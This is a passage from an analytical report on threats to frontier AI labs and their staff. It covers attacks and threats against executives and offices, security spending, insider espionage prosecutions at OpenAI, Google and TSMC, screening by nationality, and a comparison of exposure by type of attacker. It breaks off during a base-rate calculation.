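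The San Francisco Standard connected the incident to Altman, in a report summarised by Gizmodo's *Home of OpenAI CEO Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time*. Surveillance footage and Altman's security team reportedly indicated that a passenger had put a hand out of the window and appeared to fire one round near his property. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution*, calls the incident a second attack on the house but says it is unclear whether the pair were targeting Altman.

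Police booked both suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm. California has a separate, more serious offence for shooting at an occupied home, so the booking suggests that police weren't then alleging that anyone had aimed at the house, though prosecutors can choose different charges later. *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, an article in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal that relays the New York Post, reports that both suspects faced charges and pleaded not guilty. It places the shots outside Altman's home but gives no motive.

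The authorities have described the first incident as a planned attack on an AI executive. They haven't said this about the second, a shooting, and nothing public connects its suspects with Moreno-Gama or with any view about AI. The two are often counted together as evidence of a campaign against AI executives, but until a court establishes more, the shooting is weak evidence of hostility to AI.

### Threats at the offices

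Labs had faced threats before April. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after receiving information that a man wanted to harm its staff. The lockdown ended without injuries. WIRED reported that the company had linked the man to Stop AI, a protest group, which said it was committed to nonviolence.

The best account of the threats at Anthropic is a Wall Street Journal article, carried by the Hindustan Times, that draws on police records. On 15 April a man got into the company's lobby and showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and the police made no arrest. It isn't clear whether he was making a threat or believed he was passing one on.

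That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate employees' children. According to the police records, he accused the company of stealing his work. Police classed the post as a terroristic threat but didn't arrest him, and he said he had no desire to hurt anyone. In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol, and complained that he couldn't reach a real person at the company.

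Employees can't safely dismiss threats from angry customers, even over something as minor as a refund. In April 2018 a woman who resented YouTube's treatment of her videos shot and wounded three people at its headquarters south of San Francisco, then killed herself. She did not object to technology in general. A lab with hundreds of millions of users will have some who believe it has cheated, ignored or spied on them, even if the political argument about AI becomes calmer.

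Anthropic says its security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. The team follows worrying behaviour over time to notice when someone is becoming more dangerous. This could give guards useful warning about people who have contacted the company before. But it won't help much with someone the company has never heard of, and a person being tracked can still turn up.

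Smaller companies and people outside the industry have also been targeted. Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, hired extra security for its San Francisco café after someone vandalised its shuttle bus. Its chief executive says passers-by shout or curse outside every day. In early April someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre project, and left a note that read "no data centers". A count of attacks on lab staff would exclude him because he worked for neither a lab nor a data centre company, but the shooting came closer to killing someone than most of the threats in San Francisco did.

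Protest is different from violence. In March, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, activists wrote slogans on the pavement outside its office to ask employees whether it was time to quit. Some staff may have found that unpleasant, but it threatened nobody. A security team that counts it as a threat will overstate the danger to staff.

### What the threat counts measure

Liferaft, a company that scans social media and hidden parts of the internet for large corporations, told the Journal that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then declined somewhat in June. Liferaft sees more of this material than most people do, but it sells threat monitoring, so it benefits when companies are alarmed. The published figure is a ratio, so readers can't tell whether the number of threats rose from ten to seventy or from a thousand to seven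 thousand.

The ratio is harder to use because it combines threats against executives with threats against data centres. Suppose Liferaft found 20 threats against executives and 80 against data centres in February, then 40 and 660 in May. The total would have risen sevenfold, but threats against executives would only have doubled. The actual rise in threats against executives could also be much more than sevenfold. Neither count would include threats against ordinary employees.

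The period also includes the April attacks, and news of an attack makes people talk about violence, some of them approvingly. Someone then has to decide which posts are threats and which are tasteless jokes. The June decline would fit that reaction wearing off, but one month is too short to establish that. It is reasonable to conclude that hostile talk increased sharply in the spring, but much less reasonable to conclude that staff were seven times as likely to be attacked.

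Opinion surveys are an even worse measure of danger. In a Quinnipiac University survey of about 1,400 American adults in March, 55% thought that AI was doing more harm than good. That share equals more than 140 million people, almost none of whom will ever threaten anyone. Wider hostility may produce more attackers, or lead an unstable person to settle on AI rather than some other grievance, but nobody knows how strong either effect is.

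Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the firebomber was most likely a disturbed individual, but he also saw parallels with the unrest of the late nineteenth century, when technology changed faster than institutions did. Both explanations can be true, since a psychotic person can still choose a target based on the arguments around him. One attack on an executive is weak evidence of wider unrest, but a lone attacker can still do serious harm. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, acted alone out of hatred of modern technology. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23, and several of his targets worked on computers.

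The absence of injuries so far is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together had an average of 8,000 employees in 2026 and that attackers injured none of them. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to find the highest yearly rate that is still reasonably compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no cases:

3 / 8,000 = 0.000375

or about one employee in 2,700. The same limit applies to deaths. For comparison, about one American worker in 350,000 dies in a workplace homicide each year. The true risk to lab staff is probably far below the limit, but a single year without casualties can't rule out a risk a hundred times the national average.

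The calculation also wrongly treats all employees as equally likely victims. Most Americans could probably name at most ten chief executives of AI companies, so one targeted attack on a home in a year is at least one for every ten of them. A single case can't support a reliable rate, but a famous executive faces a much greater chance of an attempted attack than a typical engineer, though the engineer is less likely to have a guard nearby.

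### Spending on personal protection

Technology companies have responded by spending on executive protection. Equilar, a firm that analyses executive pay, found that 38.1% of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed such spending in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. The index has about 70 technology companies, so the increase amounts to roughly eight firms. The figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed on the stock market.

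| Company | Executive protection, 2024 | Executive protection, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | about $1.2 million | nearly $3 million |
| Oracle | $3 million | $5.6 million |
| Salesforce | about $3 million | about $4 million |

These are some of the largest increases, so they don't show what a typical company did. Most of Oracle's spending was on security at the home of its founder, Larry Ellison. AI explains only part of the rise, because the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in December 2024 also frightened boards across industries. The figures all end before the attack on Altman's home, and spending for 2026 will probably be higher.

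Anthropic reported spending $2.7 million on "personal security services" for staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the filing for its stock market listing, according to World Journal. The article doesn't give the period covered. Companies normally use such phrases for protection that counts as a benefit to particular executives, so the figure probably excludes most of the cost of guarding Anthropic's offices, which have had round-the-clock security since 2024.

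A rough calculation shows how few people such a budget can cover. If a guard costs $100 an hour, one guard on duty at all times costs

24 × 365 × $100 = $876,000

a year. Anthropic's $2.7 million would pay for about three such posts. Giving one to each of its 5,300 employees would cost $4.6 billion a year, and most of them would hate it.

Executives get protection first, which makes sense because the best-known people attract the most threats. An Anthropic security employee wrote online that his job in 2025 was to protect Amodei and that it soon grew to include the founders, other top executives and their families around the world. This leaves out researchers who become well known through papers, interviews or social media but aren't senior enough to get a guard. People who leave the company may also lose its protection immediately, though they will stay recognisable for years.

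Security spending is a poor measure of danger for the same reason. A company may spend more because it received a credible threat, because its board is nervous or because its founder has another house to protect. If a researcher receives a serious threat and moves in with a friend for a month, that adds nothing to security spending.

### How staff differ from buildings

Unlike data centres, lab staff spend most of their time away from guarded sites. Someone who spends 50 hours a week at the office is elsewhere for the other 118, or 70% of the time. On 10 April, guards confronted the intruder at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman's house also had a guard because he is the chief executive, but most employees' homes have none.

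A lab can't secure employees' homes the way it secures a data centre, because the homes belong to the employees, who may share them with people who never agreed to be guarded or watched. On a train or at a conference, employees rely on the same police as everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic now both tell staff to avoid displaying company logos outside the office, which may help against a stranger who picks a target by sight, but not against someone who already has a list of names.

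Employees can accept some risk in return for an interesting job and a large salary, but their families face some of the danger too, including children too young to consent to it. The man who threatened Anthropic's staff wrote about their children. After the firebomb, Altman, who had usually kept his family private, published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping to discourage the next attacker. The father of an Anthropic employee said he tells his son to be careful because he could easily become a target.

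Threats that nobody carries out can still harm people. A parent who reads a threat against employees' children may sleep badly, move their children to another school or give up a public role. Even if the police correctly decide that the person who wrote the threat never meant to act, the family may already have spent weeks worrying. Measures designed for property such as data centres tend to miss this harm.

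The biggest difference from attacks on buildings is that harm to a person may be permanent. An owner can rebuild a burned data centre, and a company can fill the job of an employee who is killed, but the family's loss remains. Some injuries also never fully heal. An owner can limit the harm from damage to a building by recovering faster, but protecting people depends almost entirely on prevention, apart from medical care and support afterwards.

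### States that attacked weapons scientists

Governments have killed scientists to slow weapons programmes. Between 2010 and 2020, assassins killed five people whom outside experts or officials connected with Iran's nuclear work, and Iran blamed Israel. In June 2025 Israel openly killed Iranian nuclear scientists in air strikes. Its ambassador to France put the number at 14 or more, and some of the strikes also killed relatives. These killings show that a state may attack researchers if it fears what they are building, but how far the comparison extends to AI staff is uncertain. The Iranian scientists were linked to a government programme that Israel considered a threat to its existence, and the two countries had been in covert conflict for years. Most AI researchers are civilians at private companies, and a state that killed them in California would risk severe retaliation from the United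 States. No state is publicly known to have tried. These differences could shrink if labs do more military work or if a rival government comes to see a particular model as a weapon.

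## How do attackers use staff to reach models and machines?

A state that killed an American AI researcher would risk retaliation, but one that persuaded the researcher to copy a file might never be caught. An employee is most useful to someone who wants a model or a training method while still working at the lab, with a badge and a login. Staff can be a means of access as well as victims, and sometimes they are both, as when a technician opens a door because a stranger has threatened his family.

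Guarding people and buildings is therefore partly one task. A lab that helps the technician at the first threat also protects its data centre. Sometimes one attacker targets both, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges the man accused of April's firebombing did. But fences and guards offer less protection against insiders, who have permission to enter.

### The recording device at OpenAI

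On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer with permanent residence in the United States, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

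Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings. He had allegedly sorted them by date and renamed them by content, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). At least one recording captured a meeting with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises the Financial Times. The Justice Department believes the device was installed around 28 September, two days before it was found. But prosecutors say the recordings were made throughout September, so OpenAI may have found the device quickly and still missed weeks of recording.

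The case has drawn most attention because of Alfozan's Saudi contacts. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government and used an internal AI tool to look for details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. A member of the royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI company, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. All this is consistent with spying, but much of it could also be explained by an engineer looking for a job at home. He had spoken of wanting to return to the Saudi technology industry, and his contact with the country's communications minister, who attended a round table he hosted, does not appear to have been covert.

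Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out that the indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting oral communications. To convict a defendant of stealing trade secrets, American prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to benefit somebody other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they have to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The interception charge requires proof of neither and carries up to five years in prison.

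Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he let investigators search his phone. Curiosity could explain building a recorder, but it is a less convincing explanation for a sorted archive of meetings he had no right to attend, if prosecutors have described the files accurately. However, prosecutors haven't publicly shown that he gave a recording to anyone.

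Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to seek a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The investigation is continuing, so prosecutors could still add charges.

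### What labs tell their staff about strangers

Even before the arrest, OpenAI was warning employees about spies. In one training scenario, a stranger brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee and asks about work, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. It isn't clear whether this ever happened. The company also warns of offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and attempts at seduction. Staff have to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case somebody has recruited a cleaner. Anthropic and Google give their employees similar warnings.

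Such training can work even if it makes nobody more loyal, because it can make people more likely to report an approach. Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time until one agrees or one reports it. Let *p* be the chance that a given employee agrees and *r* the chance that the employee reports the approach. The chance that the recruiter succeeds first is

*p* / (*p* + *r*)

If 2% of employees would agree to help and 8% would report the approach, the recruiter succeeds 20% of the time. If training raises reporting to 38%, success falls to 5%, even though 2% would still agree. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that one report ends the operation. A recruiter who befriends an employee for a year before asking for anything improper might never be reported.

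A case at Tesla shows how valuable one employee's report can be. In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to help criminals get malicious software into the company's network. The employee reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty. No government was publicly linked to the plot, but the offer gives some idea of what an outsider might pay for one employee's access.

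Randy Watt, who runs a company that assesses security threats, told the Journal that spies may also look for personal secrets they can exploit. Employees are easier to blackmail if they expect to be fired for admitting to a debt or an affair, so a lab can reduce the risk by letting them disclose such problems without losing their jobs. It can do little about a foreign government that threatens an employee's parents, beyond letting the employee ask for help early and move to less sensitive work without punishment.

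### Access inside OpenAI

An insider can give away only what they can access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that too many employees had access to too much. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read details of projects they didn't work on. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some staff had warned top executives and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

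OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The shared repository doesn't contain the model weights or all of the company's code. OpenAI also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the sources said it hadn't done before. One source said the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

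These accounts are compatible, because the weights can be well protected even if thousands of people can read about the methods used to train them. The sources were anonymous, and some of what they described is in the past, but OpenAI didn't deny that the shared repository exists.

The number of people with access matters even if almost all of them are honest. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. If *N* people can open it, the chance of at least one leak is

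1 − 0.9999ᴺ

which is about 36% for 4,500 people and 0.5% for 50. A lab gains far more by cutting the list from 4,500 to 50 than it could by making each of the 4,500 twice as trustworthy, which would still leave a 20% chance.

The company's repository was so large and confusing that a thief might not have found the valuable parts, Reuters reports, but AI agents can now search it. Internal assistants that answer questions from company documents can also help a thief find valuable material. If an assistant can read files that the employee using it cannot, the employee can use it to get around access controls. The assistant can also record every question, and the questions Alfozan allegedly asked are now part of the case against him.

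Tighter controls have drawbacks. Researchers who can't see one another's work repeat mistakes and wait for permission, and some of them chose the field because people in it talk openly. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. His claim is hard to reconcile with the reassignment of a quarter of the production engineers, but that happened after he left.

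### Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a system for training large models, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). He took no model weights, but the files would help a company build a training cluster.

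Ding became involved with one start-up in China and founded another, without telling Google about either. The company he founded told potential backers that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, an intern used his badge to make it look as though he was at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Google's entry records could therefore be wrong about who had entered, even when they correctly recorded the badge.

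In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out all the espionage convictions, because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the usual range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

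Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require the proof that a criminal conviction does, so they don't undo the August ruling. The remaining convictions establish only that Ding stole from Google, though several news reports still say that he stole for China.

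### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

In the TSMC case, the thief worked for one of the company's suppliers. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, part of a Japanese group that makes chipmaking machines. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about the 2-nanometre process. Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026) reports that he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its equipment and sell more of it to TSMC.

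TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them to the authorities in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It gave a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee a suspended sentence and fined the company NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but said the company could avoid the fine by paying the same total in compensation to TSMC and to the treasury. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and the engineer sentenced to six years on 30 July 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)). Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the information had reached anyone else.

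Taiwanese prosecutors have since indicted a former TSMC deputy manager who allegedly copied 21 confidential documents for use in China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to China's military. A conviction would be better evidence of a state's interest in fab employees than Chen's case, which was about selling machines.

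| Case | Material | Position in early December 2026 | Proven theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings | Awaiting trial on a recording charge | No |
| Ding, Google | Files on AI chips and clusters | Convicted, appealing | Yes, unless he wins his appeal |
| Chen and others, TSMC | 2-nanometre process information | Longest sentences final | Yes |
| Former deputy manager, TSMC | 21 documents | Indicted, no reported verdict | No |

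No physical damage has been reported in any of these cases. The closest known case of an insider disrupting a lab's computing happened at ByteDance. In 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It denied rumours that he had disrupted 8,000 chips and cost it tens of millions of dollars. He was not accused of damaging any machines. Insiders in other industries have done physical damage. In 2014 somebody inside the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium deliberately wrecked a turbine, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. Investigators never publicly identified the culprit.

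### Employees and contractors

Lab employees usually have digital access to code, documents and sometimes weights, but most have no reason to visit the data centre that trains their model. The guards, electricians, cooling engineers and cleaners who work there can often walk up to the machines but can't log in to them. An attacker who wants a training method would therefore look for a researcher, while one who wants to stop a cluster might look for a contractor. Some contract staff have digital access too. Edward Snowden worked for a contractor when he took secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, and his job gave him wide access to its computers.

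Labs have less control over contractors than over their own staff. A lab that rents a cluster can require background checks and access records in its contract, but it depends on other companies to run the checks and keep the records. Construction makes this harder because thousands of workers may come and go on a campus where part of the cluster is already running.

Equipment suppliers are a large part of the problem in a fab because their engineers install and repair machines that the chipmaker can't maintain alone. TSMC can't keep suppliers away from its processes, since a company that makes etching machines has to know something about what they will etch. Chen also needed current TSMC employees to get what he wanted, because he no longer worked there. TSMC therefore had to watch its staff's contact with people they had good professional reasons to talk to. The fine on Tokyo Electron Taiwan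 may help by giving suppliers a financial reason to supervise their own employees.

None of the prosecutions above involves a data-centre contractor. Contractors may be less interested in AI secrets or have less access to them, or data-centre owners may have dealt with incidents quietly.

### Are insiders the cheapest route for a state?

Many security specialists think it is cheaper to recruit an insider than to break in. An insider already has authorised access, knows where the valuable material is and can hear conversations that never reach a computer. The payment can be small compared with the billions a data centre costs. Prosecutors at the 2022 trial of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing Saudi Arabia private information about critics of the kingdom. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought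 even amateurs could use people to get at a lab's know-how.

Besides paying the recruit, a state pays for the officers who meet them, for approaches that fail and for agents who turn out to know nothing useful. Meanwhile, hacking has become cheaper. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach some internal systems, including the shared code repository, Reuters reports. They didn't have to recruit anyone. Hacking may now cost less than bribery for reaching code on a connected system, but recruiting a person is still likely to be cheaper for reaching a conversation or an offline computer.

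The court record can't settle the comparison because it includes only people who were caught. After Alfozan's arrest, Watt said that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". His company sells threat assessments, and one arrest doesn't show how many others there are. If companies catch one insider in seven, the four cases in the table imply a total of 28, but if they catch half, the total is eight. No one has measured the rate. Counts of hacks have the same problem, since a company may never notice that an intruder has copied its files.

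Caught insiders are also unlikely to be typical. A careless thief who founds a company on his employer's secrets is easier to find than a trained agent who copies a few documents and stays in his job. Ding copied files for about a year, and Chen collected information for up to two years. If people with little apparent training could last that long, a careful agent could probably last longer. The proven thefts show that insiders are a practical way to steal the knowledge behind clusters and chips. They are weaker evidence that states prefer this method, because Ding and Chen both had commercial motives and no court has found that a government directed either of them.

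### Screening by nationality

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some Trump administration officials regard Chinese employees as a security weakness. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, says in Mint's *AI national security threat* that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information even without stealing a model. A spy could learn a lot just by finding out what a lab is working on and who its partners are.

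Nationality is a poor way to find spies, though it is not completely irrelevant. A government can more easily pressure someone whose parents live under its police, and it may find it easier to appeal to that person's patriotism. But suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are foreign, and five insiders, of whom three are foreign. Foreign employees would then be six times as likely to be insiders, but if the lab dismissed all of them, it would lose 997 loyal people to remove three insiders, and two would remain.

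The known cases don't fit this well either. Abouammo spied for Saudi Arabia but had American and Lebanese citizenship. Nationality wouldn't have distinguished Chen's sources from the thousands of other engineers at TSMC. Past prosecutions are also a risky guide, because investigators who look mainly at Chinese employees will find mainly Chinese offenders. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases had collapsed and critics said it had treated people of Chinese descent unfairly.

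Excluding researchers could help China, the rival it is meant to stop. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, calls it "strategic self-harm" because it pushes talent elsewhere and speeds up China's efforts to develop its own technology. FAS, an American science policy group, similarly argues that a scientist denied a government research grant over an affiliation still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money abroad. Neither argument rules out restrictions on the most sensitive work, where Simon supports targeted safeguards. The size of the loss is uncertain, since a researcher rejected by one lab may join another American company rather than leave the country.

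*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends vetting people by risk instead. A lab could base its checks on the access a job gives and apply them to everyone in that job, including citizens. It could ask about outside companies, large debts and pressure from any government, and repeat the questions as people's circumstances change. Ding's undisclosed start-ups would have been a better warning than his nationality, though a form would have revealed them only if he had answered honestly or someone had checked his answers.

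## Does the answer change with the attacker?

The most exposed asset depends on the attacker, because lone extremists, organised violent groups, criminals, states working in secret and states at war want different things and can reach different places. Ding wanted a company of his own and Chen wanted to sell machines, so both sought knowledge rather than hardware. Somebody who believes that AI will kill everyone has no use for a chip design and may target an executive's home instead.

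### Lone extremists

A lone extremist usually wants to punish someone or stop something he fears. He can reach a house, office lobby or building site in his own country, but he will rarely get into a guarded data hall. The most important fabs are across the Pacific from most people who hate American AI companies.

The attackers who firebombed Altman's gate and shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house chose homes, while the Nashville bomber and the man who plotted against Amazon in Virginia chose company buildings. Another technology drew similar attacks in the spring of 2020, when people who believed online rumours that 5G signals caused Covid-19 set fire to more than 70 British phone masts, and some threatened or assaulted telecoms engineers in the street. They chose unguarded targets. Most people who work for the owner of a frontier data centre have no guards at home, unlike the data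 centre itself.

The evidence that lone attackers endanger lab staff is moderate, because there have been real cases but only a few. The evidence that they endanger training clusters is weaker, and there is almost none for chip fabs.

### Organised violent groups

A group can plan for longer than one person and keep up a campaign until an industry's work becomes too expensive to continue. No such group is publicly known to have attacked a frontier lab or a leading-edge fab, so the evidence comes from other industries.

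In March 2024, left-wing extremists calling themselves the Volcano Group attacked the electricity supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin and stopped production for about a week. In September 2025, arsonists cut off power to about 50,000 customers in Berlin, some of them for two and a half days. An anonymous letter said the target was a nearby technology park, but most of the people who lost power had no connection to the park.

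Other groups have targeted staff. From 1999 a campaign called Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty tried to close a British company that tested products on animals. Extremists attacked employees' homes and cars, and in 2001 three masked men beat the managing director outside his house. Campaigners also pressured the company's banks, insurers and suppliers. A similar campaign against AI could target the builders and electricity companies that a lab depends on, whose staff may not expect it. We can't infer from these precedents whether such a group will form around AI.

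### Criminals after money

Criminals make money through theft or extortion, so they gain nothing by destroying a cluster but might by threatening to disable it. AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, and American export controls have created demand from buyers who can't get them legally. Half-finished wafers are worthless to thieves, so fabs are more exposed to malicious software than to theft. Such software can do damage even when it isn't aimed at fabs. In August 2018, a version of the WannaCry ransomware entered TSMC's network on a new machine and disrupted production for about three days.

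Criminals who want money could also target rich employees. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers to press for a ransom before police freed him. Anthropic's stock market listing could make some of its staff very rich and make their wealth widely known. But shares are harder to hand over under threat than cryptocurrency, so the danger to them is probably smaller.

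There is strong evidence that criminals steal hardware, extort companies and kidnap wealthy people, but little evidence that they have done any of this to frontier labs or their staff. Some cases may be unreported, because victims who pay have good reasons to keep quiet.

### States acting secretly in peacetime

A state at peace with a rival wants to copy the rival's work, find out how far it has got or slow it down, without provoking retaliation. The state can reach training clusters, chip fabs and lab staff through hackers, recruits and suppliers. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme for months while engineers looked for faults.

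Russia has used less sophisticated methods in Europe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 3 suspected Russian attacks there in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Targets included transport, government and industry. In 2024 American officials reportedly warned Germany of a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of an arms company that supplies Ukraine. Russia denied it. If the report is right, a state may be willing to kill a company's chief executive in a country it is not at war with.

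States can also hide behind other attackers. An arsonist hired online by an intelligence officer may look like an ordinary criminal and think he is one. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how states compete over AI, adds that information operations could amplify local resentment of data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. A lone extremist might then attack a site without knowing that a foreign government had encouraged him.

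There is strong evidence that states steal from and sabotage other industries. The evidence that they steal from chipmakers and labs is moderate, and no court has yet found a government behind a major case. The evidence that they sabotage clusters is weak, and such sabotage may go unnoticed.

### States at war

A state at war wants to weaken its enemy's forces and economy and has less reason to hide its attacks. The evidence is strongest for this attacker, because different belligerents have openly attacked data centres, an older chip plant and nuclear scientists. Both sides attacked data centres in the Gulf conflict. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a strike on 11 March hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards.

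Military use makes a data centre a more likely target. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Fortune (2026) that he expects more attacks if data centres become hubs for military information. Fortune also cites reports that American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, during their strikes on Iran. A lab that wins a defence contract can therefore make its cloud provider's data centres more likely targets.

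Range limits which states can strike a site. Iran can hit Bahrain but not Indiana, and the few states that could hit a campus in Indiana with missiles would be starting a war with the United States. TSMC's main fabs, by contrast, are within easy reach of China.

### The three assets compared

The ratings below are judgments about exposure over the next few years, and they don't account for how severe the consequences of an attack would be. "Low" means a harmful attack would be surprising, "medium" means it wouldn't be surprising, and "high" means one has probably happened already or would be likely under the condition given.

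| Attacker | Training clusters | Chip fabs | Lab staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extremists | Low: guards keep most of them out | Low: far away, and few people hate them | Medium: homes and journeys have little protection | Moderate for staff, weak for the rest |
| Organised violent groups | Medium: similar groups have cut power to technology companies | Low: no known campaign | Medium: campaigns elsewhere followed people home | Good in other industries, none at frontier labs |
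| Criminals after money | Medium for theft and extortion, low for destruction | Medium for malicious software, low for burglary | Medium: some are rich, and many have valuable access | Good on motive, thin on labs |
| States in secret | Medium: within their reach, but no confirmed sabotage | Medium: process secrets are valuable | High for recruitment, low for violence | Moderate for theft, weak for sabotage |
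| States at war | High within range, low elsewhere | High in a war over Taiwan, low elsewhere | Medium near targets or in weapons work, low elsewhere | Strong for cloud sites, weaker for the rest |

### What base rates can tell us

A base rate is how often something happens in a large group of similar cases. The best-known source of base rates for political violence is the Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland, which lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. It includes only attacks by non-state groups and individuals with a political, economic, religious or social goal, so it leaves out both kinds of state attacker and criminals who only want money. It has categories for telecommunications and utilities but none for data centres.

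Researchers at the same university counted 239 bombings and arsons by environmental and animal-rights extremists in the United States between 1995 and 2010, about 15 a year. Nobody died in them. But those movements generally told their supporters not to hurt people, and somebody who thinks an AI company is about to kill his family may not accept that rule.

American utilities have to report serious disturbances, including suspected attacks, to the Department of Energy. By press counts, about 185 of these reports in 2023 involved physical attacks, vandalism or threats. The industry's information-sharing centre received about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and similar incidents that year, and about 3% of the incidents caused a power cut or another operational problem. The second count is about 15 times the first, mainly because the two have different thresholds for reporting.

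The difference matters when someone applies these figures to AI. Suppose that the United States has 55,000 large substations, that every report concerned one of them and that 50 frontier data centres attract incidents at the same rate. The Department of Energy's figure gives

50 × 185 / 55,000 = 0.17 incidents a year

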